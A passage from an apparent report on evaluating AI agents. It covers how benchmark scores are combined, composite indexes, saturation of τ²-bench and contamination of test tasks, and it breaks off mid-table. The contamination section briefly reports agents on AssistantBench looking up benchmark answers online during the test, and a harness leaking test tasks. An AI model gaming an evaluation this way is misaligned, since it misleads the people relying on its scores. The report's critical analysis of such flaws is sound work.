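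The ratio also depends on which models are included, because adding a weak model increases the variance between models. The two open-weight models trailed the closed ones by 18 to 29 points on average. In the five-model version of *General Agent Evaluation*, their scores also collapsed on particular agents or benchmarks, which Bandel and colleagues call "generality sinks". An average hides such a collapse, so anyone choosing one of these models needs the score for each benchmark and agent.

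On more than half of the benchmarks, the best general agent matched or beat the top published score of a system built for that benchmark. This is good evidence that an agent can do well without special preparation, but weaker evidence that such preparation is useless, because the specialised systems may have used older models.

### What the translation may change

A common protocol makes agents easier to compare, but it can also change the test. The leaderboard's maintainers warn that their scores may differ from those on the original leaderboards, partly because they left out the prompts and adjustments that developers often tailor to a single benchmark.

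An agent's scores may differ between benchmarks because of the form its actions take. AppWorld's designers expected agents to write code, so an agent that makes one tool call at a time faces a different task. On Tencent's E-Bench, every model scored higher when it wrote code, so an agent's AppWorld score can depend on its interface as well as its planning.

Long tool lists can also affect scores. Shortlisting tools improved the results of every model tested and made some failing combinations usable. Without a shortlist, an agent that could do the task may still score low because it couldn't find the right tool.

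The protocol also has to translate the end of an episode for all five agents. Otherwise, some episodes may go ungraded, as happened on Princeton's leaderboard. Exgentic lets the tester choose the model that plays the simulated customer, so the customer can differ too. The study first appeared in February 2026, a month before Sierra corrected the airline and retail tasks, so wrong answer keys presumably lowered some of the original scores.

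A builder can check such a protocol by running a benchmark's own reference agent both directly and through the protocol, with the same model, tasks and simulated user. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the protocol has changed the test. If the scores agree, the protocol works for that agent, but it may still disadvantage agents that use a different interface.

### Ways to combine scores

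Suppose agents X and Y attempt two suites of tasks, one with 300 tasks and one with 50. X passes 90% of the large suite and 40% of the small one. Y passes 84% and 60%. The better agent depends on how the evaluator combines the results:

| Method | X | Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all 350 tasks | 83% | 81% | X |
| Average the two suites | 65% | 72% | Y |
| Average the ranks | 1.5 | 1.5 | Tie |

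Pooling the tasks gives the large suite 86% of the weight only because its builder wrote more tasks, while averaging the suite scores gives each suite half. X leads whenever the large suite has more than 77% of the weight (0.20 / 0.26), and Y leads below that. A company can choose weights by estimating what share of its own work resembles each suite. A public leaderboard has no single workload, so equal weights are a reasonable default if the suites really are different. Three domains of the same benchmark could count as one suite.

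Both leads could be due to chance. If each agent ran every task once and the evaluator treats the runs as independent, X's 2.3-point lead has a standard error of 2.7 points and Y's 7-point lead has one of 5.1. Averaging the suites makes the result less precise because the 50-task suite gets half the weight. Adding tasks to that suite would help more than choosing a different formula.

Comparing agents by average rank avoids the question of whether 70% means the same on both suites, but it discards the size of each lead. Adding a third agent can also change how the first two compare, even if their scores stay the same. With only X and Y, each agent ranks first on one suite and second on the other, so they tie with an average rank of 1.5. If agent Z then scores 87% on the large suite and 30% on the small one, X keeps its average of 1.5, but Y falls to third on the large suite and its average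 becomes 2.

An evaluator can also adjust for what an agent earns by doing nothing:

```
adjusted score = (score − baseline) / (100% − baseline)
```

If a do-nothing agent passes 5% of the large suite and 38% of the small one, X's adjusted scores are 89% and 3%, and Y's are 83% and 35%. X's 40% on the small suite is only 2 points above the do-nothing agent's score. The adjustment increases Y's lead in the average from 7 points to 13.

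The adjustment assumes that an agent passes every task that requires no write, and that its other passes come from tasks that do require one. A real agent might complete many difficult writes but fail some no-write tasks by granting requests it should refuse, and its adjusted score would then be too low. Separate scores for the two kinds of task would show these failures, so they are better wherever the benchmark publishes results by task.

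Averages have a further problem when agents have attempted different benchmarks, since an agent that skipped the hard ones gets a higher average. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, was designed for students who sit different exams. The research group Epoch AI uses it to combine benchmark scores into the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

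```
expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))
```

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three from the scores and gives a range of uncertainty for each model. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

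The same percentage score can correspond to different capabilities on two of its benchmarks. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. By the formula, a score of 70% corresponds to a capability of about 156 on WeirdML and 149 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch applies the method to a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end give little information about where the model belongs. Two suites would not be enough to place X and Y.

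The formula also assumes a single capability, so the more capable of two models has the higher expected score on every benchmark. It therefore cannot describe an agent that is better at one kind of work and worse at another, and it would treat the opposite results of X and Y as noise. That is acceptable in a summary of overall progress, but not when a company is choosing an agent for one of the two kinds of work.

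### Composite indexes

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which readers are likely to see in headlines, is a weighted average of test scores. Version 5.0.1, current since November 2026, combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Only one evaluation, AutomationBench-AA, tests stateful business workflows across apps. It counts for 5% of the index, so a model that gained 20 points on it would gain one point on the index.

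An overall score can hide large differences between categories. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who publishes profiles of models, lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 overall, with 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. The overall score would be a poor guide for a company that wanted the model for office work.

The stated weights do not fully determine how much each test matters. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a number based on comparisons between agents' work, which Artificial Analysis converts to a score between 0 and 1:

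```
component score = (Elo − 500) / 2000
```

A lead of 100 Elo points becomes 5 percentage points and, at a weight of 15%, adds 0.75 points to the index. A model would need a lead of 15 percentage points on AutomationBench-AA to gain as much. If Artificial Analysis divided by 1,000 instead of 2,000, the same Elo lead would add twice as much to the index at the same weight. A test on which all the models score the same doesn't affect their ranking, whatever its weight.

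The cost figures weight tasks differently from the score. Since version 4.1, Artificial Analysis has divided the total cost of running the index by the number of tasks, so each task counts equally. In version 5.0.1, a set of 3,000 factual questions makes up 58% of the tasks, not counting repeated runs, but only 15% of the score. The cost per task is therefore a poor estimate of what an agent would cost on long business workflows.

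Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for particular professions. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives AA-Briefcase a 30% weight in the finance and accounting index, twice its weight in the main index. The company bases these weights on how often each kind of work occurs in the profession. For readers in that field, this is easier to defend than weighting categories equally.

The main index changes often, because its maintainers want harder tasks, more private test sets and fewer tests on which the leading models all do well. Its customer-service component shows how much can change in a year:

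| Version | Date | Component | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | September 2025 | τ²-bench telecom added | Not listed |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | τ³-bench banking replaces telecom | 14% |
| 4.2 | September 2026 | τ³-bench banking | 5% |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | AutomationBench-AA replaces banking | 5% |

A 20-point lead on the banking tasks added 2.8 points to the index score in June, one point in early September, and nothing by the end of September.

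Totals from different versions are therefore not comparable. Although the models had not become worse, the top score fell from 73 on the previous version to 50 on version 4.0 when it appeared in January 2026, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

Rescaling the old scores would not solve this. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63 on version 4.1.1. Later that month, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about new models, listed GPT-5.6 Luna at 52 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 one point above it. Version 4.3 followed in September:

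| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | 38 | −14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 53 | 36 | −17 |

The three models' scores fell by different amounts, and the two lower-scoring models swapped ranks, so subtracting a fixed number of points from every old score would get at least two of them wrong. Measuring progress requires scores for old and new models on the same version, or on one unchanged component. But even a component can change without being renamed. Version 4.1.1, for example, introduced new grading models and a new release of the banking tasks.

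### One general ability or many separate ones

A single index makes most sense if all the scores reflect one general ability. The choice of tests would then matter little, because a better model would do better on any of them. If results are specific to each environment, a model's total depends on which environments the index includes.

Several analyses suggest that a general ability underlies scores on different benchmarks. Epoch AI compared model rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, although another passage on the same page reverses the two figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks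 and found that a single factor, a weighted combination of the scores, accounted for 75% of the variance.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two earlier studies that found the same pattern, with mean correlations of 0.56 and 0.73.

Much of this agreement may come from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test. Suppose a model's generation accounts for 80% of the variance on each of two benchmarks, and the generation averages on the two are perfectly correlated. The overall correlation will be 0.8 even if scores within each generation are unrelated. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations. A buyer usually chooses among models released within a few months of each other, so the overall correlation is little help with that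 choice.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analysed models from different periods separately. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code, the main factor accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models to reason at length. The drop fits the idea that models have become more specialised, but the later figure comes from only four models. With so few, the main factor would account for at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks had nothing in common.

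Results on agent tasks give less support to the idea of a single ability. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the main factor explained about half of the variance in benchmark scores. A second factor, of borderline statistical significance, had high weights for simulated office work and computer use and negative weights for video and hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, which matches Anthropic's emphasis on agents at the time.

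*APTBench* (2025) reports weak, mostly negative correlations between general tests, such as MMLU and GSM8K, and agent benchmarks that include τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks. Comparing models of similar strength could produce this result, and those general tests no longer separate strong models well. The correlations are fair evidence against using such tests to choose an agent, but they do little to show that models with more general ability are worse agents.

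Microsoft's ThinkingBox is a more direct test because its domains share the same software and grading rule. Claude Opus 5 ranked above GPT-5.4 overall but clearly trailed it on hotel bookings. If a single ability determined the results, Opus 5 should have led there too. Which model does better can therefore depend on the environment, even when the interface stays the same.

High correlations between benchmark scores would be consistent with two explanations, which Epoch calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, a single ability improves and raises every score. In the contingent one, developers train many unrelated skills separately because customers want them all. A model with a deep general ability should do well in a new environment without preparation, while a model with many separately trained skills might not. Epoch regards its second factor as slight evidence for the contingent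 explanation.

The builder of a suite with several environments can test this on a small scale by predicting each agent's score in one environment from its scores in the others, then checking the predictions against the actual scores. The test should use only agents released at about the same time. If the errors are no larger than chance would produce, the environment makes the average more precise but adds little new information about which agent is better. If the errors are larger, the builder should report its score separately, because the average would mislead anyone whose work resembles that environment.

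## Judging whether a benchmark is saturated

People call a benchmark saturated when the leading agents all score about the same on it, so it adds little to a comparison between them. They also call it saturated when scores approach 100%, or when scores stop rising because wrong answer keys keep agents from passing the remaining tasks. A benchmark can meet any one of these conditions without the others, and what its builder should do next depends on which one it meets.

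| Condition | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Scores near 100% | τ²-bench telecom, 99.3% | Count the tasks that the leader still fails |
| Scores near the ceiling that faulty keys allow | Possibly τ²-bench retail in early 2026, 91.9% | Audit the tasks that strong agents fail, then rerun the agents on corrected ones |
| Leading agents too close to rank | SWE-bench Verified, where the top ten span 3.6 points | Compare the agents task by task |

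### A test for each condition

When the leading agent scores near 100%, a benchmark can no longer show that a new agent is better. With one run per task, a statistically significant lead requires passing at least six tasks that the rival fails. If the leader fails five tasks or fewer, even a perfect successor cannot achieve a significant lead. The leader reaches this point at 90% on a 50-task benchmark, about 96% on the 114 telecom tasks, and 99.5% on 1,000 tasks.

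Wrong answer keys lower the highest score an agent can be expected to reach. Amazon audited τ-bench and estimated that faulty tasks limited retail scores to about 92%. In February 2026, before Sierra corrected the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91.9% on τ²-bench retail, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). An agent that has reached such a limit fails the same few tasks on every run, and an auditor who reads those tasks finds errors in their answer keys. On corrected tasks, its score should rise to nearly 100%. The match between 91.9% and 92% is only weak evidence that Opus 4.6 had reached the limit, because the audit covered an older version of the tasks, and the model may have failed some sound tasks and passed some faulty ones.

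The top agents can also be statistically tied at scores well below any ceiling. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, sort agents into tiers. They start with the top agent, move down the ranking, and open a new tier whenever an agent is significantly worse than the first agent in the current tier. They compare agents task by task and adjust for the number of pairs tested.

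In September 2024, the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. Two years later, the top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed a single tier, because their scores were too close for 500 pass/fail results to separate. The test could still detect a gap of about 6.3 points four times out of five. Some tasks also remained unsolved, as the ten agents together solved only 91% of them.

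### An index of how tightly the leaders cluster

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a tie among the leaders "stagnation" and reserve "saturation" for a tie near the benchmark's ceiling. Since nobody usually knows the ceiling, they use the best score so far in its place. Their index therefore measures only how close the leaders are. It compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, on a benchmark of n tasks:

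```
n_eff = √n
SE    = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅)/n_eff )
R     = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
index = exp(−R²)
```

The index approaches 1 when the gap is small compared with its expected error, and Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation. For the five models in Anthropic's February table, the index is 0.93 on telecom and 0.62 on retail.

The square root in the first line keeps huge test sets from dominating the survey, but it also makes 114 tasks count as about 11. The gap between first and fifth on retail is 9.9 points, or 2.2 ordinary standard errors, which most researchers would call significant. With the full 114 tasks in the formula, the retail index falls from 0.62 to below 0.01, and the telecom index falls from 0.93 to 0.48. The same change left only 18% of the surveyed benchmarks in the same saturation category, although the overall order of the benchmarks changed little.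 The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether one is saturated.

By this measure, 29 of 60 text benchmarks were highly saturated. The share was 43% among those less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Benchmarks with more tasks had lower values, but this is partly because the formula's expected error shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Private test sets were no less saturated than public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help. Sets written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced sets of similar age.

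A single saturation label for a whole benchmark can mislead. AIMS's *tau2-bench* page in Stanford's measurement database lists τ²-bench's saturation status as "Yes" in one entry covering the airline, retail and telecom domains, even though the three have had very different histories.

### τ²-bench telecom from 34% to 99%

When Sierra released τ²-bench in June 2025, telecom was its hardest domain, and gpt-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks. Eight months later, Anthropic published these scores:

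| Model | Telecom | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 91.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.7% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.2% | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0% | 85.3% |

Opus 4.6 attempted each task five times at maximum reasoning effort. If every trial covered all 114 telecom tasks, it failed about four of 570 attempts. The first and last models in the table differ by one or two tasks per run. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed at 98.9%, according to *Tau2 Telecom*, LLM Stats' page of scores that developers report for their own models.

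Scores are also near the ceiling on an independent leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*. In November 2026, JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 led it at 99.1%, or about one failure per run, and GLM-4.7-Flash scored 98.8%. "Flash" models are usually the small, cheap versions in a family. When they match or beat much larger models, the test has probably become too easy to be a good measure of general strength.

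However, telecom is saturated only under favourable settings. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.2 on the telecom tasks with its default reasoning effort. It passed 55% of them with one simulated user and 62% with another, compared with 98.7% in Anthropic's table. The two evaluations may differ in more than one setting, but reasoning effort is the most likely cause of the gap. A company that plans to run a model at low effort can still learn something from testing it on telecom.

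The airline domain never had such a rise. Anthropic left it out of the February results because Sierra had not yet fixed loopholes in the airline policy that Anthropic had reported with its previous model. After the corrections of March 2026, the best airline score on OpenRouter's page was 80%, so the leader still failed 10 of the 50 tasks. That leaves enough room for a better agent to show a significant lead.

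Artificial Analysis dropped telecom from its main index in June 2026, though it still publishes a telecom leaderboard with models as recent as GLM-5.2. Developers kept reporting telecom scores at least into spring 2026. In a survey of technical reports for 117 models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026, 25 had a telecom score.

### What the Benchmark Health Index measures

That survey is the basis of an index for 158 benchmarks by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*. One of its three components measures resistance to saturation:

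```
static     = 1 − Σ(θ × score) / Σθ
dynamic    = 1 − (mean score + 30 × daily gain)
resistance = 0.8 × static + 0.2 × dynamic
```

Scores run from 0 to 1, and the sums cover the models with a reported result. The weight θ is a model's capability, estimated from how often it beats other models on the other benchmarks. The static part is 1 minus the weighted average score. The dynamic part projects the recent trend 30 days ahead, with a floor of zero. The other two components are discrimination, which measures how widely the models' scores spread, and impact, which measures how many capable models have reported results on the benchmark.

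| Benchmark | Resistance | Discrimination | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench telecom | 0.11 | 0.90 | 25 |
| τ²-bench retail | 0.17 | 0.58 | 18 |
| τ-bench retail | 0.27 | 0.52 | 15 |
| MCP-Atlas | 0.32 | 0.50 | 14 |
| τ²-bench airline | 0.38 | 0.69 | 12 |
| τ-bench airline | 0.48 | 0.59 | 15 |
| MCPMark | 0.49 | 0.45 | 4 |
| Toolathlon | 0.54 | 0.52 | 14 |

Telecom correctly receives one of the lowest resistance scores and one of the highest discrimination scores. The middle 80% of its models span 64 points because the list mixes models from early 2025 with much stronger ones from 2026. Telecom separates those two groups very well but cannot rank the leaders. The combined index places it 20th of 158, well above MCP-Atlas at 46th, so the index is not a useful guide for comparing the newest models, and the scores of the top few are better for that purpose.

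Wrong answer keys inflate the original airline tasks' resistance score of 0.48. The formula measures the distance to 100%, but the wrong keys limited even correct agents to about 70%. The weighted average was 52%, so only about 18 of the remaining 48 points were attainable. Faulty keys make a benchmark look less saturated by this measure, and correcting them would lower its resistance score. Zhu, Wang and colleagues instead attribute the 0.48 to complex booking and refund rules that are hard to learn as templates. The two airline rows also come from different sets of models, which accounts for some of the difference between 0.38 and 0.48.

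Toolathlon had the most room for improvement of the eight benchmarks in April 2026, with a weighted average of about 46%. The best score on the banking domain of τ³-bench was 37.4% in May. Newer models have probably raised both figures.

MCP-Atlas shows that leading models can be hard to rank even when they score only around 60%. In Anthropic's February table, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.3%, GPT-5.2 scored 60.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.5%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points on a single run of 1,000 tasks, so these gaps are weak evidence for any ranking. Opus 4.6 scored 62.7% when Anthropic lowered its reasoning effort from maximum to high, which would move it from third place to first.

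### New tasks in the same domains

Writing new tasks for the same shop, airline or phone company is the direct way to learn what a high score means. Keren and colleagues did this with TASTE, a method that picks a sequence of tools and then has a language model invent a customer who needs it. This reverses the usual order, used for τ-bench, of inventing a customer first and then working out the tool calls.

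The method starts with a simple statistical model that predicts each tool from the previous two. This model generates sequences of tools, a language model labels each sequence as plausible or implausible, and the statistical model updates its counts from both kinds. For example, if a sequence changes a reservation after cancelling it, the update makes that combination less likely in later rounds. In the airline domain, 87% of the sequences were plausible after 3,000 rounds, compared with 7% for tools picked at random.

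A clustering step then picks a varied set from 2,000 sequences per domain by grouping similar sequences and keeping the most central one in each group. Swapping two tools that do nearly the same job, such as searching for direct flights and for one-stop flights, counts as a small difference, while swapping a read for a write counts as a large one. The final set has as many tasks in each domain as τ²-bench.

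Gemini 3 Flash writes a request and the necessary database records for each sequence. An agent must then show that the task is possible by solving it, given the correct calls in shuffled order with some of the arguments removed.

In the last step, Gemini 3 Pro makes the task harder without changing the correct sequence of tools. It may make the customer vague, or have them give wrong information or demand something the policy forbids. It may also add decoys to the database, such as a flight on the right route with no free seats. The new set, called τᶜ-bench, cost $725 to generate, or about $2.60 per task.

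Keren and colleagues tested 11 pairings of agent and simulated user on the new tasks and on Amazon's corrected version of the old ones. The table gives the average scores for five of these pairings.

| Agent | Simulated user | Airline, old and new | Retail, old and new | Telecom, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | 82%, 56% | 87%, 55% | 94%, 61% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | 72%, 34% | 88%, 44% | 90%, 55% |
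| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | 72%, 64% | 67%, 54% | 81%, 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | 57%, 49% | 92%, 59% | 55%, 44% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | 49%, 41% | 47%, 47% | 53%, 48% |

The abstract's two ranges for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.82–0.94 on the old tasks and 0.28–0.61 on the new ones, do not measure the same thing. The 0.28 is the airline pass^3, which was 0.68 on the old tasks. With GPT-5.2 simulating the user throughout, average scores fell from 82–94% to 55–61%, which is still a large drop.

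### Shallow skill or harder tasks

Keren and colleagues conclude that high scores on the old tasks often reflect saturation rather than a robust ability to solve tasks. Their comparison of the tasks before and after the last step, which made them harder, suggests that most of the drop in scores came from added difficulty. On airline and retail tasks, this step cut the success rates of two agents by 36% to 55%. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate fell by 50% to 53% in total from the old tasks to the new ones, with the same simulated user. The new combinations of tools alone therefore probably lowered its success rate only a little.

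If the agent had only memorized the old tasks, it should also have done badly on new tasks that were no harder. The task versions from before the last step come closest to testing this, but their unusually explicit instructions make them easier in another way. A fairer test would pair each old task with a new one that has equally clear instructions and an equally cooperative customer.

The new tasks showed differences between models that the old ones did not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash tied at 72% on the old airline tasks with the same user, but Claude led by 30 points on the new ones, a gap of about three standard errors even with only 50 tasks. In retail, Gemini 3 Flash went from 21 points ahead of Claude to 10 points behind. The two models' good results with cooperative customers did not carry over equally to difficult ones, so the old airline scores support only the claim that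 an agent can handle cooperative airline customers.

Faulty new tasks could also lower scores. When Keren and colleagues tried their solvability check on old tasks with known faults, it rejected all 8 faulty airline tasks, but the published precision implies that it accepted about 2 of the 9 faulty retail tasks. They also read the 15 new tasks that no pairing had solved and found all of them valid. Faults therefore probably explain little of the drop, although this second check would have missed a task with a wrong answer key if at least one pairing had passed it.

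### When pass/fail scoring causes the tie

Dong and colleagues argue that saturation is often the fault of the scoring, although the usual response is to make the tasks harder. In their view, a single pass/fail score discards most of what happened in a run. They distinguish pass/fail scores that are too coarse, as on SWE-bench Verified, from those that are capped, so that excellent work counts the same as adequate work.

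The evidence for the cap comes from ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests where better solutions earn more points. By average contest performance, the top ten models form three tiers. When Dong and colleagues regraded the same runs as pass or fail against the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and all ten fell into one tier. Nearly half of the runs had beaten the median contestant, but the pass-or-fail grades did not show by how much.

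Raising the pass mark did not solve the problem. A mark at the level of the contest winner split the newer models into two tiers, but it gave 89% of the older models a score of zero on every contest. They propose a graded score instead:

```
score = gate × min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)))
```

J is the quantity that the task measures, such as a program's running time. J_base is its value for a weak baseline, which scores 0, and J_ref is its value for a strong reference solution, which scores 1. The gate is 0 if the run breaks any hard requirement and 1 otherwise. The limit of 3 keeps one extraordinary result from dominating the average.

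This graded score restored the three tiers on ALE-Bench. On MLE-bench, a set of data-science competitions, it separated the leaders less well, into three tiers instead of the four from pass/fail scoring. Graded scoring is useful mainly where most leading agents already pass.

### How far graded credit could carry over to databases

Most database tasks have no quantity to grade. For example, once an agent has sent a refund to the right card, it can't do the task any better. Dong and colleagues checked 20 τ²-bench tasks and found none in which the grader compares a quantity with a threshold, though the sample is small enough that up to 10% or 15% of the tasks might still do so. For benchmarks without a quantity to grade, they offer only a stricter gate and a separate measure of cost.

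A benchmark builder could write new tasks that ask the agent to optimize a quantity. Suppose a cancelled flight strands eight passengers, and the agent must rebook them with as little total delay as possible. A plan would have to follow the policy and leave other bookings alone, so one that puts someone in a cabin the policy forbids would score 0. If a simple rebooking causes 40 hours of delay and an expert's plan causes 20, a valid plan that causes 16 scores log(16/40) / log(20/40), or 1.32.

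This lets an agent beat the reference only if the expert's plan can be improved. With eight passengers and a few flights, a program can find the best plan, and no agent can beat it. Mei Davis's task is the extreme case. It measures how much money she saves, but only two choices are permitted, and the answer key already has the better one. Scheduling, stock allocation and route planning are more promising, because the number of possible plans grows quickly. But they are a small part of clerical work, and a benchmark built only from them would no longer test refunds and address changes.

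Partial credit for unfinished work is easier to add, and Agent-Diff already counts how many of a task's assertions hold. But partial credit cannot separate agents that finish nearly everything. On ALE-Bench, credit for results below the reference left the top ten agents in a single tier. On telecom, an agent that scores 99.3% can gain at most 0.7 points. Partial credit could help more on the banking tasks or Toolathlon, where agents fail often enough for their failures to differ.

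### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Where it helps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the keys | Scores have stopped at a ceiling below 100% | The reviewer can make new mistakes |
| Harder or more varied tasks | Leaders fail too few tasks | Old scores no longer compare |
| More tasks of the same kind | Leaders are close but still fail often | Labour, and more episodes to run |
| Stricter repetition | Agents have similar averages but different consistency | Faults in the benchmark count against every agent |
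| Partial credit | Agents fail often, in different ways | A half-finished refund earns points |
| Cost as a second axis | Agents are equally successful | Prices change, and cost is not ability |
| Retirement | A perfect agent could not show a lead | The record of progress ends |

I would correct the answer keys first, because the other remedies are hard to judge while correct work is still marked wrong. A stricter grader can also separate agents. When Dong and colleagues used strengthened tests for SWE-bench Verified, the number of agents tied for first fell from 23 to five. A database benchmark could similarly check whether the customer agreed before each write, or whether the agent broke the policy while producing the right records.

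Requiring more repeated successes separates agents less well than it appears to on a benchmark as easy as telecom. Suppose one agent passes 99.3% of its attempts and another 98.0%, and the failures fall on tasks at random. Their pass^5 scores would be about 96.5% and 90.4%, so the gap grows from 1.3 points to about 6. But both gaps are based on the same results, roughly 4 failures for one agent and 11 for the other in 570 attempts each, and the standard error grows along with the gap. Repetition is much more useful where agents differ in consistency, as GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 do on ThinkingBox.

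Cost can separate agents that tie on success. Among the six tied leaders on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that logged their tokens, Dong and colleagues found a sevenfold difference in median tokens per run. Cost should be reported separately from quality, though. When they combined the two in one number on ALE-Bench, the newer models' ranking correlated slightly negatively with their contest ratings, because cost varied so much more than quality. For a company choosing among five agents that all pass 98% of the kind of tasks it needs done, cost may be the only figure that still matters.

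Replacing a benchmark makes new results harder to compare with old ones, a problem that rarely falls on the benchmark's builder. In 57 reports on major models from seven laboratories, Dong and colleagues could compare only a third of the agent results with those of the same laboratory's previous model. Running a few old agents on the new tasks restores much of this comparability. When Dong and colleagues split ALE-Bench into an easier "old" half and a harder "new" one, three agents run on both were enough to link the two scales, with an accuracy within 1 to 3 points of rerunning every old model.

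Akhtar and colleagues advise builders to decide, while designing a benchmark, when to revise or retire it. For a stateful benchmark, one rule could be to stop ranking agents once the top agent fails five or fewer tasks after an audit of the answer keys. The tasks remain useful for checking new releases. An agent that scores 99% on telecom may be no better than one that scores 98%, but if an agent drops from 99% to 90% after an update, something has gone wrong with the model or the software around it.

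## Contamination and training towards the benchmark

The best score on τ²-bench's telecom tasks reached 99% within eight months of the benchmark's release, and part of the rise may come from models having already trained on the tasks or very similar ones. Contamination is the exposure of a model or harness to a benchmark's tasks, answers or close copies before the test. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) lists contamination among the flaws that audits have found in widely used agent benchmarks.

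| Route | Documented case | Is it cheating? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks or answer keys in the training data | Only suspected for τ-bench | Yes, if deliberate |
| Test tasks in the harness's prompts | HAL's few-shot agent on τ-bench | Yes, if deliberate, and the score is invalid either way |
| Training in the benchmark's own environment | AgentLM on AgentBench | No, if the developer says so and keeps the test tasks apart |
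| Training on synthetic tasks that resemble the benchmark | Auto-BenchMax on τ²-bench and MCP-Atlas | Disputed |

### Leaked tasks and answer keys

Sierra published τ-bench's tasks and answer keys in 2024, so web pages collected for training after that may include them. A model that had memorized the key to Mei Davis's task could return the right bottle without comparing any prices. Deliberately training on the keys is cheating, but the score is just as misleading if a web crawler collected them by accident.

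Saved logs can also expose answers. For example, HAL's airline logs included the grader's reference actions. HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page offers encrypted logs for download, which prevents web crawlers from reading them, but a developer can still decrypt them.

An agent with web access can also look up the answers during the test. Princeton's team found eight cases of this on AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks. The agents got the answers from the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face or from an online paper. τ-bench's agents have no search tool, so they can't look up the answers this way.

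People suspect that leading models have memorised τ-bench's answer keys mainly because the keys are easy to find. High scores don't settle the question, because a model that had improved without memorising the keys would also score well.

### Test tasks in the harness

A leak in a harness is easier to prove, because the test tasks sit in a file that people can read. Princeton's HAL team ran the airline tasks with a few-shot agent, which shows the model worked examples before it starts. The harness came from τ-bench's official code repository, and its file of examples contained tasks from the test set. The team found this through automated log analysis after finishing the runs, and removed the agent's results from the leaderboard on 8 December 2025.

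Nothing suggests that the leak was intentional. Excluding the demonstrated tasks would have fixed only part of the problem, because an example of a correct cancellation also helps an agent with other cancellations. Worked examples are a normal part of a harness as long as they come from tasks outside the test set.

### Training in the benchmark's own environment

τ²-bench divides its tasks into a training split and a test split, so a developer can train an agent on some of the requests and test it on the rest. This is ordinary practice in machine learning. But the split separates only the requests. The agent meets the same tools and policy in the test as it did in training, so its score shows how well it handles new requests in a familiar business. A company that trains an agent for its own systems wants exactly that figure. Someone comparing models on a leaderboard usually wants to know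 how they would do in an unfamiliar business.

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of an agent's skill depends on the familiar details. In trajectory-SFT (supervised fine-tuning), a smaller model learns to imitate recorded runs of a strong model working through tasks in an environment. The AgentLM models, for example, learned from runs in AgentBench's environments.

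Gu and colleagues changed only the names of the actions, replacing them with synonyms in one version (`click` became `press`) and with meaningless symbols in the other. The agent still received a full description of what each action did, so an agent that reads the descriptions should score about as well as before.

These are the scores on WebShop, a simulated online store in AgentBench:

| Model | Trained on AgentBench runs | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
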